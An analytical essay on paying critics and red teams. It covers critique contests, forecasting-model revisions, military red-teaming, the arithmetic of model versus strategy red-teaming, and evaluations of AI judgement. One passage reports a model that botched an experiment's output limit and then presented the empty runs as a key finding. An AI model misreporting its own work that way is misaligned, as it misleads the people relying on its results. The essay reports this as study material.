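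A computational physicist who writes as titotal then published a critique of the model almost as long as the model's documentation. Titotal derived the formula above and showed that one of the arguments for the curve was either invalid or supported the opposite conclusion. They also noticed that a graph the project had used in publicity didn't match a typical run of the model. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, replying for the project, accepted these last two points, promised corrections and paid $500. They said the critique wouldn't change their overall forecast much, though Lifland soon added a note saying that it might. That July he moved his median date for human-level AI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

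The biggest revision came in December, when the AI Futures Project's rebuilt *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the median date for fully automated coding to about three to five years later. Most of the shift came from a new estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research before it can do all the coding. Titotal had also criticised that part of the old model, in a section that Lifland and Kokotajlo said they hadn't had time to examine closely. They don't credit titotal with the later change and may well have reached it independently. But a payment made soon after a critique appears can't reflect what the person whose model was criticised comes to accept six months later.

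The project also reports that better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did. This is encouraging for anyone who pays critics, because a critic can find a modelling mistake without waiting for new evidence.

### Attacks on the foundations

GiveWell's other first prize went to Noah Haber, who criticised the way it ranks programmes. Suppose GiveWell knows that one programme does 10 units of good per dollar. Another does 8, but the evidence for it is poor, so GiveWell's estimate is equally likely to be 3 or 13. If GiveWell always funds the programme with the higher estimate, half the time it will choose the second and get 8 units instead of 10. Neither estimate is biased, but choosing the highest one favours programmes that GiveWell knows little about, a problem economists call the winner's curse.

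The objection could affect the whole list, though it counts most against the uncertain programmes. GiveWell had known about the problem for years without fully dealing with it. Haber recommended simulating the uncertainty in every important input. GiveWell worried that this would make its models harder to follow, and couldn't yet say how the critique would change any particular estimate. It paid $20,000 for the critique, the same as for the list of corrections on water.

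The effective altruism contest invited a much wider range of criticism, from fact-checking to philosophy. Vaintrob and colleagues offered an extra $100,000 for work likely to cause a very significant change of course, but the judges didn't award it. The top prizes went to a review of GiveWell's model with a companion piece, a review of an influential forecast of AI progress, and a new framework for population ethics. The judges weren't sure that even the GiveWell pieces, which earned $25,000, should change any of GiveWell's recommendations.

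One judge suspected that the more an entry attacked the movement's foundations, the fewer clear recommendations it made. Laying new foundations and working out what to do about them each take a lot of work, so few entrants did both. The rules may have added to this, since they favoured focused criticism that recommended a specific, realistic action. An entrant who thinks the whole enterprise is mistaken may have no realistic action to suggest to the people running it.

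Zvi Mowshowitz entered a critique of the contest itself. *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* asks readers to consider what the judges would not reward, according to the announcement, and what that implies about the movement. The judges, all of whom had a conflict of interest, awarded it $1,000, although many of them disagreed with its claims.

For its contest, Open Philanthropy asked only two basic questions, whether human-level AI would arrive by 2043 and how likely it was to cause an existential catastrophe. One of the two $50,000 first prizes went to an essay arguing that financial markets aren't pricing in such AI within the next 30 years. The other went to an essay arguing that human evolution is no evidence that an AI's abilities will suddenly advance beyond its alignment. Both are serious challenges to an organisation that makes large grants on AI risk. Yet Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing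 the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, explains that the judges sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected. Asked how much the winning essays had changed the judges' views, Schukraft replied that nobody should assume they had changed them very much.

Open Philanthropy spent $225,000 on a contest that was mainly about changing beliefs, but it didn't change them much. The contest promised six prizes, so the judges had to choose the six most useful essays even if no essay moved their views far. Some readers saw that the winners were sceptical and concluded that Open Philanthropy was becoming less worried about AI. Publishing the judges' probabilities from before and after the contest would have prevented this misunderstanding.

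The panel's starting estimates of the risk ranged from about 5% to about 50%. An essay that convinced one judge at 5% and another at 50% that the answer was 27.5% would have changed both their minds a great deal without changing their average. Anyone who scores belief change should therefore measure it separately for each judge.

Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Schukraft calls "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview".

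### Persuasive and wrong

A contest like these treats the plan's owner as a judge, much like the programs that mark attacks on a model, and an owner has a precision too. Suppose that ten of 100 entries identify a real, decisive flaw in the treaty. The officials find seven of those ten convincing, along with 10% of the other 90. They change their minds 16 times, and only seven of the changes (44%) are improvements. (These figures are invented.)

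If the officials could check the entries as GiveWell can check a spreadsheet, they might be persuaded by only 2% of the bad ones, and about 80% of the changes would be improvements. A bigger prize could lower the share of improvements by attracting more entries. With 300 entries, still only ten of them sound, and the original 10% error rate, the share falls to 19%. This is a reason to pay more freely for corrections that someone can verify than for arguments about the distant future, even though those arguments may concern much larger mistakes.

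A large prize also gives people a reason to study the judges. Open Philanthropy kept its panel anonymous so that entrants wouldn't tailor their entries too closely to one person's beliefs.

Even a correct objection can move the owner further from the truth. Suppose the treaty has a 40% chance of success, and the officials' estimate is also 40%, but only because two errors cancel out. They overrate the inspectors by ten points and underrate public support by ten. A critic who corrects only the first error lowers their estimate to 30%, so they pay the critic and switch to the licensing law, which is a worse plan with a 35% chance.

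Something like this could happen with *AI 2027*. The old model, which included the faulty curve, gave median dates of 2027 to 2028 for superhuman coding, and its replacement gave 2032. Within about three months of publishing the replacement, the AI Futures Project had moved back towards earlier dates. If AI takes over coding completely in 2028, the old model's forecast will have been more accurate than its replacement's, even though the old model was worse and titotal was right about the curve.

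Karger and colleagues proposed scoring readers' forecasts before and after they read a memo. This avoids paying for memos that make forecasts less accurate, but scoring has to wait until the outcomes are known, a delay the contests avoided.

### Holding the owner to it

An owner may also resist a good objection because accepting it would be expensive or embarrassing. Beckstead wrote that entrants could reasonably doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit that doing so had been a mistake.

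In response, he published his own probabilities in September 2022, along with the payments offered for changing them. He used "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean, roughly, AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less.

| Claim | Starting probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control causes an existential catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
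| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |

Beckstead chose the $500,000 thresholds as positions that would significantly change the Future Fund's thinking about AI. Setting them in advance stops an owner from deciding, after reading a good critique, that a fall from 15% to 7% doesn't matter much.

The same $1.5 million was easier to win by lowering someone's probability of catastrophe than by raising it. Lowering it from 15% to 3% takes evidence that is about 5.7 times as likely if there will be no catastrophe as if there will be one. Raising it from 15% to 75% takes evidence that is 17 times as likely if there will be a catastrophe as if there won't.

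An unclaimed top prize wouldn't show that the owner was stubborn, either. Someone with consistent beliefs can't expect their probability for a claim to rise on average, because if they did, they should raise it now. A person who starts at 15% should therefore see at most a 20% chance (15 ÷ 75) of ever reaching 75%, however good the critics are. The chance of getting there within the three months the contest was due to run would be much lower.

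The owner still has discretion when a prize uses thresholds. Only Beckstead could say whether his probability had fallen to 7% or stopped at 8%, and $500,000 depended on the answer. He therefore added a panel of superforecasters to review a selection of the most popular or nominated entries. If they thought the Fund had wrongly denied someone a large prize, that person could receive at least $200,000. Beckstead acknowledged that superforecasters had proved themselves only on short-term questions, but he thought of them as an impartial lay jury.

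Nobody found out whether any of this worked, because FTX filed for bankruptcy that November. The Future Fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead added a note that the prizes would very probably go unpaid.

Open Philanthropy considered outside judges for its own contest but decided against them because it thought they would struggle to represent what its staff believed. It accepted the risk that the staff would miss an excellent point written in an unfamiliar style.

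The choice of judge makes a real difference, because two critiques of GiveWell went through two contests. The effective altruism panel, which was independent of GiveWell, gave Alex Bates $25,000 for a review of GiveWell's model and a companion piece, and gave the deworming critique $1,000. GiveWell paid $5,000 for Bates's review and $20,000 for the deworming critique. The amounts aren't strictly comparable, since part of GiveWell's reason for the larger payment was that the critique had helped to inspire its contest. But GiveWell knew which of the two would change its estimates more, while the panel could more easily reward a method that other organisations might copy. (Bates also won $25,000 from Open Philanthropy the next year, which is a sign of either a very good critic or a very good contestant.)

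Independent judges also don't help if the rules steer critics away from the most important objection. One entry to the effective altruism contest argued that the movement depended heavily on Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, and had failed to acknowledge the resulting conflicts of interest. The panel considered it but gave it no prize. Vaintrob and colleagues had cautioned entrants against criticising the actions or motives of specific individuals. That caution is a sensible way to prevent personal attacks, but it also discourages criticism of a major donor, and Bankman-Fried's foundation funded the prize.

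FTX collapsed weeks after the judges announced the winners. The entry had warned about conflicts of interest, not fraud, so the collapse doesn't prove that the panel misjudged it. But contest designers should ask which objection the funder would least like to read, and check that the rules allow it.

A bet pays out according to what happens, whether or not the owner changes their mind. Diego Basch, a sceptic, has an even $100 bet with the AI Futures Project that AI won't reach the project's superhuman coding milestone by the end of 2028, and an outsider will judge the result. The project found that most of the bets people offered came down to whether AI progress would explode in 2027 or 2028, so ten such bets would answer only that one question.

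### Reasons in writing

The Future Fund warned entrants that it wouldn't explain its rejections. This saves a lot of work, but a rejected critic can't tell whether the argument had a fatal flaw or the judge didn't finish reading it.

GiveWell published its thinking on the two first-place entries. The Romers wanted GiveWell to include one more study in its estimate of how many lives clean water saves. GiveWell left the study out because the effect was implausible across the study's whole range of uncertainty, it disagreed with the other strong evidence, and including it would greatly change the combined result. Readers can now dispute these reasons. For example, the large change in the combined result makes the decision important, but doesn't by itself make the study less trustworthy.

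Written reasons are also useful later. In their reply, Lifland and Kokotajlo separated the mistakes they accepted from the points they disputed and the section they hadn't properly examined, so readers of the December revision can see that the largest change came in an area the reply had left mostly unanswered.

Gerber wants to extend the 2015 revision of Intelligence Community Directive 203 to war plans. It requires intelligence analysts to identify their core assumptions, present credible alternatives, and explain in writing why they set those alternatives aside. Gerber would also have planners recheck their core assumptions every time they update a plan, and forecasts could prompt checks between updates.

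If Central Command had applied such a rule in 2013, a planner might have written that the Afghan forces would hold because American airstrikes and maintenance contractors would continue to support them. A later planner would then have known to watch for changes in that support. Once the United States began withdrawing it in 2020, anyone who reread the file could have seen that the reason for the prediction was becoming less true.

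Planners can satisfy the rule without taking an objection seriously. They can write "considered and judged unlikely", which is almost useless because nothing that happens afterwards can contradict it. A better rule would require them to name the fact that their rejection depends on and say what would make them reverse it.

Good reasons take time to write. One GiveWell researcher read all 49 entries and found 100 separate suggestions in them. At that rate, the 341 entries in the effective altruism contest would contain about 700 suggestions. Answering them at an hour each would take one person more than four months of full-time work. Officials who received that many objections to a treaty could write full reasons only for those that would change the plan if true, and a single line for each of the others.

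## How much to invest in each practice

An organisation that pays people to look for flaws in its plans could pay them to attack its AI models instead. The expected return on a block of either kind of work is roughly

P(finding a real flaw) × P(somebody acts on it) × loss avoided.

The first factor covers only flaws that nobody else would have found in time. If the developers were going to fix a bug next week anyway, finding it today prevents very little loss.

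Suppose the officials preparing the AI treaty have 100 hours of a red team's time. Their inspectors will use an AI assistant that reads and sends email, so the team could attack the assistant or look for flaws in the treaty. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

| | Attack the assistant | Red-team the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding a real flaw | 60% | Somewhere from 1% to 20% |
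| Chance that somebody acts on it | 80% | 20% |
| Loss avoided | $1 million | $50 million |
| Expected return on 100 hours | $480,000 | $100,000 to $2 million |

The officials are less likely to act on an objection to the treaty, partly because it's harder to confirm. Planners can also accept an objection and still do nothing about it, as they did at Central Command. But a flaw in the treaty could waste the money spent on inspectors, monitoring devices and everything else that depends on the treaty.

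The two returns are equal when the team has a 4.8% chance of finding a real flaw in the treaty. The team should attack the treaty if the chance is higher than that and the assistant if it is lower. The range of 1% to 20% is a guess, but the critics' past records won't narrow it much, because events rarely show whether an objection was right.

The formula also leaves out the harm from mistaken objections. A tester can rerun an attack on the assistant before anybody pays for a fix, so false alarms about the assistant do little harm. Suppose 100 hours on the treaty also have a 10% chance of producing a mistaken objection that would do $10 million of damage if the officials acted on it. They act on 20% of objections, so this lowers the expected return by 0.1 × 0.2 × $10 million = $200,000 and raises the break-even chance from 4.8% to 6.8%.

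A rule that made the officials take objections more seriously would help less than one might hope. If they acted on 40% of objections instead of 20%, they would also act on twice as many bad ones, so the break-even chance would fall from 6.8% to 4.4% rather than halving.

### What it is worth to measure the unknown chance

Suppose the officials think the team's chance of finding a real flaw in the treaty is equally likely to be 1% or 12%. The average is 6.5%, just under the break-even figure, so they should have the team attack the assistant, for an expected return of $480,000.

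If they could learn the true chance first, half the time they would learn that it's 12%. Red-teaming the treaty would then return 0.12 × $10 million − $200,000 = $1 million, which is $520,000 more than attacking the assistant. Knowing the true chance is therefore worth half of $520,000, or $260,000, for each 100 hours of the team's time.

No real test of the team would be that reliable. The next table gives the value of a test whose result, "12%" or "1%", is sometimes wrong.

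| How often the test is right | Worth per 100 hours of red-teaming |
|---|---|
| 100% | $260,000 |
| 80% | $150,000 |
| 60% | $40,000 |
| 50% | Nothing |

A planted-flaw test is the obvious candidate, but nobody knows how well a team's score on one predicts its skill at finding real flaws in a treaty. If the test is right only 60% of the time and costs $100,000, it isn't worth running to decide how to use 100 hours. It probably is worth running to decide how to use 1,000 hours, although the test's value won't quite grow tenfold, because later hours tend to turn up fewer flaws than early ones.

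If the officials were sure that the chance was between 1% and 3%, no test would be worth buying, because they would attack the assistant whatever the result.

### The case for each use of the money

The benefits of model red-teaming accumulate. Once the developers have fixed a leak, a tester can check every later version for it with almost no effort, and the testers improve with practice. A client can also tell within weeks that a testing team is bad and replace it, whereas a bad strategy team could keep its contract for years.

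Some people openly prefer feedback to planning, though they aren't usually discussing red-team budgets. Séb Krier, for example, argues for trial and error in his objections to Plan A. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarises a 2026 RAND strategy paper on superintelligence in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026). The paper describes, but doesn't recommend, a strategy called "acceleration", which relies on "markets, competition, and rapid-iteration" to make AI safe.

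Both arguments hold only if the errors are survivable. A company whose assistant leaks its accounts can repair the assistant and carry on, but two governments that sign a bad treaty may not get to try another. Model red-teaming also can't fix a plan that rests on a false assumption. Making every monitoring device impossible to fool would achieve nothing if someone could train a superintelligence on hardware the treaty doesn't cover.

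That is the best argument for strategy red-teaming, and Gerber makes it about the US military. Gerber writes that the military spends billions trying to predict its adversaries and "almost nothing testing whether its own plans make sense". Gerber considers the most dangerous problem to be an unexamined assumption on which an entire plan depends. To planners who say they have no time for red-teaming, Gerber replies that it lets them discover mistakes in the briefing room, where they are far easier to correct than on the battlefield. In the formula, an early objection avoids a larger loss than a late one.

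Neglect can be a reason to invest more in a practice. If nobody has looked hard at a plan, the first few hours of work may find an obvious problem, as when writing out the draft of Plan A revealed that it needed verification technology that didn't exist. But people may also neglect a practice because it doesn't work very well, and then doing more of it won't help.

The evidence that red-teaming strategies works is thin. In *Maximize Your Returns*, a US Army War College article, Oren (2026) argues that the Army should put trained red-team members in its divisions, brigades and battalions. Oren cites a retired general who credits red-team analysis with helping the 7th Infantry Division during the American invasion of Panama. Another example is the deception before the Normandy landings in 1944, when the Allies invented an army under General Patton and kept German forces waiting for it near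 Calais.

Both operations succeeded, but Oren doesn't compare them with operations that had a red team and failed. They are also mostly examples of understanding the enemy, since the Allies fooled the Germans by working out what German commanders were likely to believe. According to Gerber, billions already go to predicting adversaries, so these successes do little to support spending on people who question their own side's assumptions.

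The third option, which Gerber also supports, is to run cheap trials before spending much on either. The article proposes that each command, or the whole department, should "study which approaches work best under what conditions" to guide its investments. Gerber guesses that commands that plan continuously for major wars, such as European Command, need permanent red teams. Africa Command and Space Command, which plan less continuously or have a narrower technical focus, might need only outside reviews when they update a plan.

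If the return on strategy red-teaming is as uncertain as it seems, the arithmetic above favours trials. But waiting for their results also has a cost. If the team really has a 12% chance of finding a flaw in the treaty, every 100 hours it spends on the assistant while the officials wait gives up $520,000. An organisation that dislikes criticism can also delay it indefinitely by asking for more studies.

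The officials could avoid most of this delay by letting the team start on the treaty with a small budget and collect data as it works. The team would write down each objection with a probability and a signpost, and someone would record whether the drafters changed anything. These records won't include the dozens of settled objections needed to measure a critic's accuracy, but they could quickly show that the drafters ignore everything the team says. In that case the second factor in the formula is close to zero, and finding more flaws would be a waste of time.

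### What organisations spend now

The US Army opened its red-team school, the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, in 2004. Gerber traces this to the planning failures in Iraq, which included overestimating what the Iraqi security forces could do.

Oren, citing *Forbes*, writes that the Army defunded the school in October 2021 and moved its $2.5 million to other priorities. In September 2024, an Army database still listed 235 red-team positions across the active Army, the National Guard and the Reserve. The Army may have had fewer trained people than that, since Oren complains that it lacks them. The Army's main planning manual mentions red-teaming ten times in more than 400 pages.

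The nearly $90 billion that the United States spent on the Afghan forces can't justify spending $2.5 million on the school until somebody estimates the chance that the school's graduates would find a flaw and get someone to act on it. The school would have broken even on average with a 1-in-36,000 chance of saving the $90 billion, but the same is true of any other $2.5 million programme that might conceivably have improved decisions about Afghanistan. Gerber's contrast between billions and almost nothing has a similar weakness, because the article gives no figures for either side.

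For AI, the available evidence is more about capacity than budgets. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR may measure a model some time after its release, or skip it, because of limited capacity. So even work with fairly clear results can be short of people.

On the strategy side, RAND began a programme on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence in December 2023, according to RAND's *On the Geopolitics of AGI*. It brings together technologists, diplomats, economists, philosophers and others. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) reports on 26 games RAND ran about severe economic disruption caused by advanced AI. The players discussed which capabilities and plans a government would need before such a crisis.

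Whether those games count as strategy red-teaming depends on whether the players question the games' premises. Gerber distinguishes war games, which test how a plan stands up to an adversary's moves, from red teams, which question the plan's assumptions. A plan can therefore do well in a game and still rest on a mistake about an ally's army. Players who accept the designers' scenario may learn a lot about responding to a crisis without asking whether the scenario is the right one.

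One explanation for these patterns is that sponsors fund work whose results they can measure. A testing team can show its sponsor a falling attack success rate, while a strategy team can only list disasters that didn't happen and might not have happened anyway. When a budget shrinks, the strategy team could easily be cut first.

The military examples don't fit this explanation well. Predictions of what an adversary will do in ten years are also hard to score, yet by Gerber's account this work still gets billions. The armed services all have the same difficulty measuring red-teaming, but they treat it very differently from one another. According to Oren, the Marine Corps mentions it 61 times in its planning publication, while the Air Force gives it two paragraphs in its doctrine on operations and uses it only to play the enemy.

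Gerber blames the decline on lack of time, limited resources and resistance to being challenged. The Army defunded the school about two months after Kabul fell, which also suggests that a visible failure isn't enough to protect a budget, although the decision may well have been made earlier. Having measurable results probably helps a team defend its funding, but whether the commander wants to hear its findings seems to matter at least as much.

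### Faster progress where a computer can check the answer

The link between measurement and progress is clearer in AI training. Developers improve models partly by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for good results. It works best when a program can check the result, such as whether code runs or a proof is valid.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, found that time horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. These horizons use a 50% success rate, rather than the 80% in the *AI 2027* model. The best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

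METR also gave models work that requires judgement. It asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task that resembles judging objections to a plan about as closely as any in these experiments.

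*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) offers similar evidence. It compares the time horizons implied by benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google measured on real work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. But a real task can be messy and still have a checkable answer, so only part of that gap concerns work that nobody can check.

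The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks its own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two leading models met 65% of the standards Epoch would apply to an employee. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that needed judgement.

One of the failures is a warning for anyone who wants an AI critic. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the output limit too low for them to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these empty runs as a key finding about the models' abilities. A person at Epoch could spot the mistake by checking the experiment's setup. If the same model had misunderstood a treaty and reported a fatal flaw in it, no log would have shown where it went wrong.

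A follow-up a few weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A client choosing an AI critic by its benchmark scores could therefore miss a large difference in judgement.

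Judgement appears to be improving. The earlier version of Anthropic's model, Fable 5.1, was one of the two leading models in October, which both scored 65%. If Epoch graded both rounds in the same way, the newer version gained 17 points. Newsroom America also reports that METR's staff now rate the latest models' test designs as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That is hard to reconcile with the verdict that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can meet the bar without being worth using. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, so a gap in measured progress may partly reflect the difficulty of measuring it.

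But if AI does keep improving fastest at attacks whose success a computer can check, an organisation's human staff may need to spend less time on model red-teaming, even though each dollar spent there finds more. If AI tools find most of the assistant's flaws before the officials' team arrives, the team's chance of finding another one might fall from 60% to 15%. The return on its 100 hours would then fall from $480,000 to $120,000, and the break-even chance for red-teaming the treaty would fall from 6.8% to 3.2%.

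AI will also make it very easy to raise objections to a plan, but not as easy to check them. A model could write 1,000 objections to the treaty in an afternoon. Checking them at three hours each would take one person more than a year and a half. The officials could also use AI to help check the objections, particularly those about contradictory dates and bad arithmetic. But for objections about how a government would behave, they'd be relying on the kind of judgement that METR found to be weaker in AI than in people.

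### Plans that depend less on foresight

If critics can't reliably predict how a plan will fail, an organisation might spend the money on a plan that needs fewer correct predictions. RAND's superintelligence paper recommends such a plan, a "Freedom of Action" strategy, for the United States. As Clark summarises it, the government would invest in AI safety and in technology for verifying agreements, learn to track the most advanced AI at home and abroad, modernise its security institutions, and prepare plans for a crisis. It would not yet commit to any of the paper's seven broad strategies, which range from American dominance to a global moratorium.

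The choice among them depends on five questions that nobody can answer yet.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI close to becoming too dangerous? | Buy time and build defences | The case for faster development is stronger |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist stably? | Building and deploying it looks better | Restrain or suppress it |
| Can countries cooperate to hold AI back? | Cooperative strategies become available | Only coercion could hold it back |
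| Can one country gain a decisive lead? | The United States might act alone | No country can dictate terms |
| Can a government suppress rival AI programmes? | Deterrence becomes possible | Rivals can press ahead regardless |

Even if every answer were yes or no, there would be 32 combinations, and a detailed plan for one could be useless in most of the others.

Other researchers give similar advice. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, recommends that the United States aim to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than try to win a race or slow one down. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes resilience and risk management the core of a competitive AI strategy. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi,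 2025) compares six possible strategies and ends with "no-regret steps" that could begin a comprehensive one.

A few measures seem worth taking under almost any strategy. IAPS's *Strategic Visions in AI Governance* compares nine visions of how governments might manage advanced AI and finds that better cybersecurity at AI companies is desirable in nearly all of them. Increasing America's lead over China is not as widely desirable, because it looks less valuable in visions that try to preserve a balance of power.

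For everything else, keeping options open costs money. Clark's main conclusion from the RAND paper is that the United States needs to spend a lot now, even if this mainly buys the ability to choose later. He compares the current approach to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on brakes or seatbelts.

Waiting for a trial can also lower the chance of success. In the chip-tracking example, the officials gave the treaty a 40% chance of success overall, or 46% if tracking worked, which they thought 70% likely. They gave the licensing law 35% either way. If they prepare both plans and choose after a reliable trial of the tracking system, their chance of success is 0.7 × 46% + 0.3 × 35% = 42.7%, which is 2.7 percentage points higher than if they sign the treaty at once. But if companies keep training more powerful models in the meantime, and this lowers each plan's chance by three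 points, the officials would do better to sign without waiting.

Some options also interfere with one another. In one strategy in RAND's paper, the United States and China develop superintelligence together and pool their computing power. In another, the United States prepares to destroy foreign AI programmes if necessary. If the United States visibly prepares to do that, it will find it harder to persuade China to develop superintelligence jointly.

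So a strategy red team could still test this kind of plan by asking whether the government would notice in time which of the 32 situations it was in, since an option is wasted if it expires before anyone knows to use it. The red team could also look for a future in which a supposedly safe investment does harm. Verification technology is a likely place to start. RAND's paper recommends it so that governments can sign agreements later, but Krier's worry about repression would apply to this technology too.
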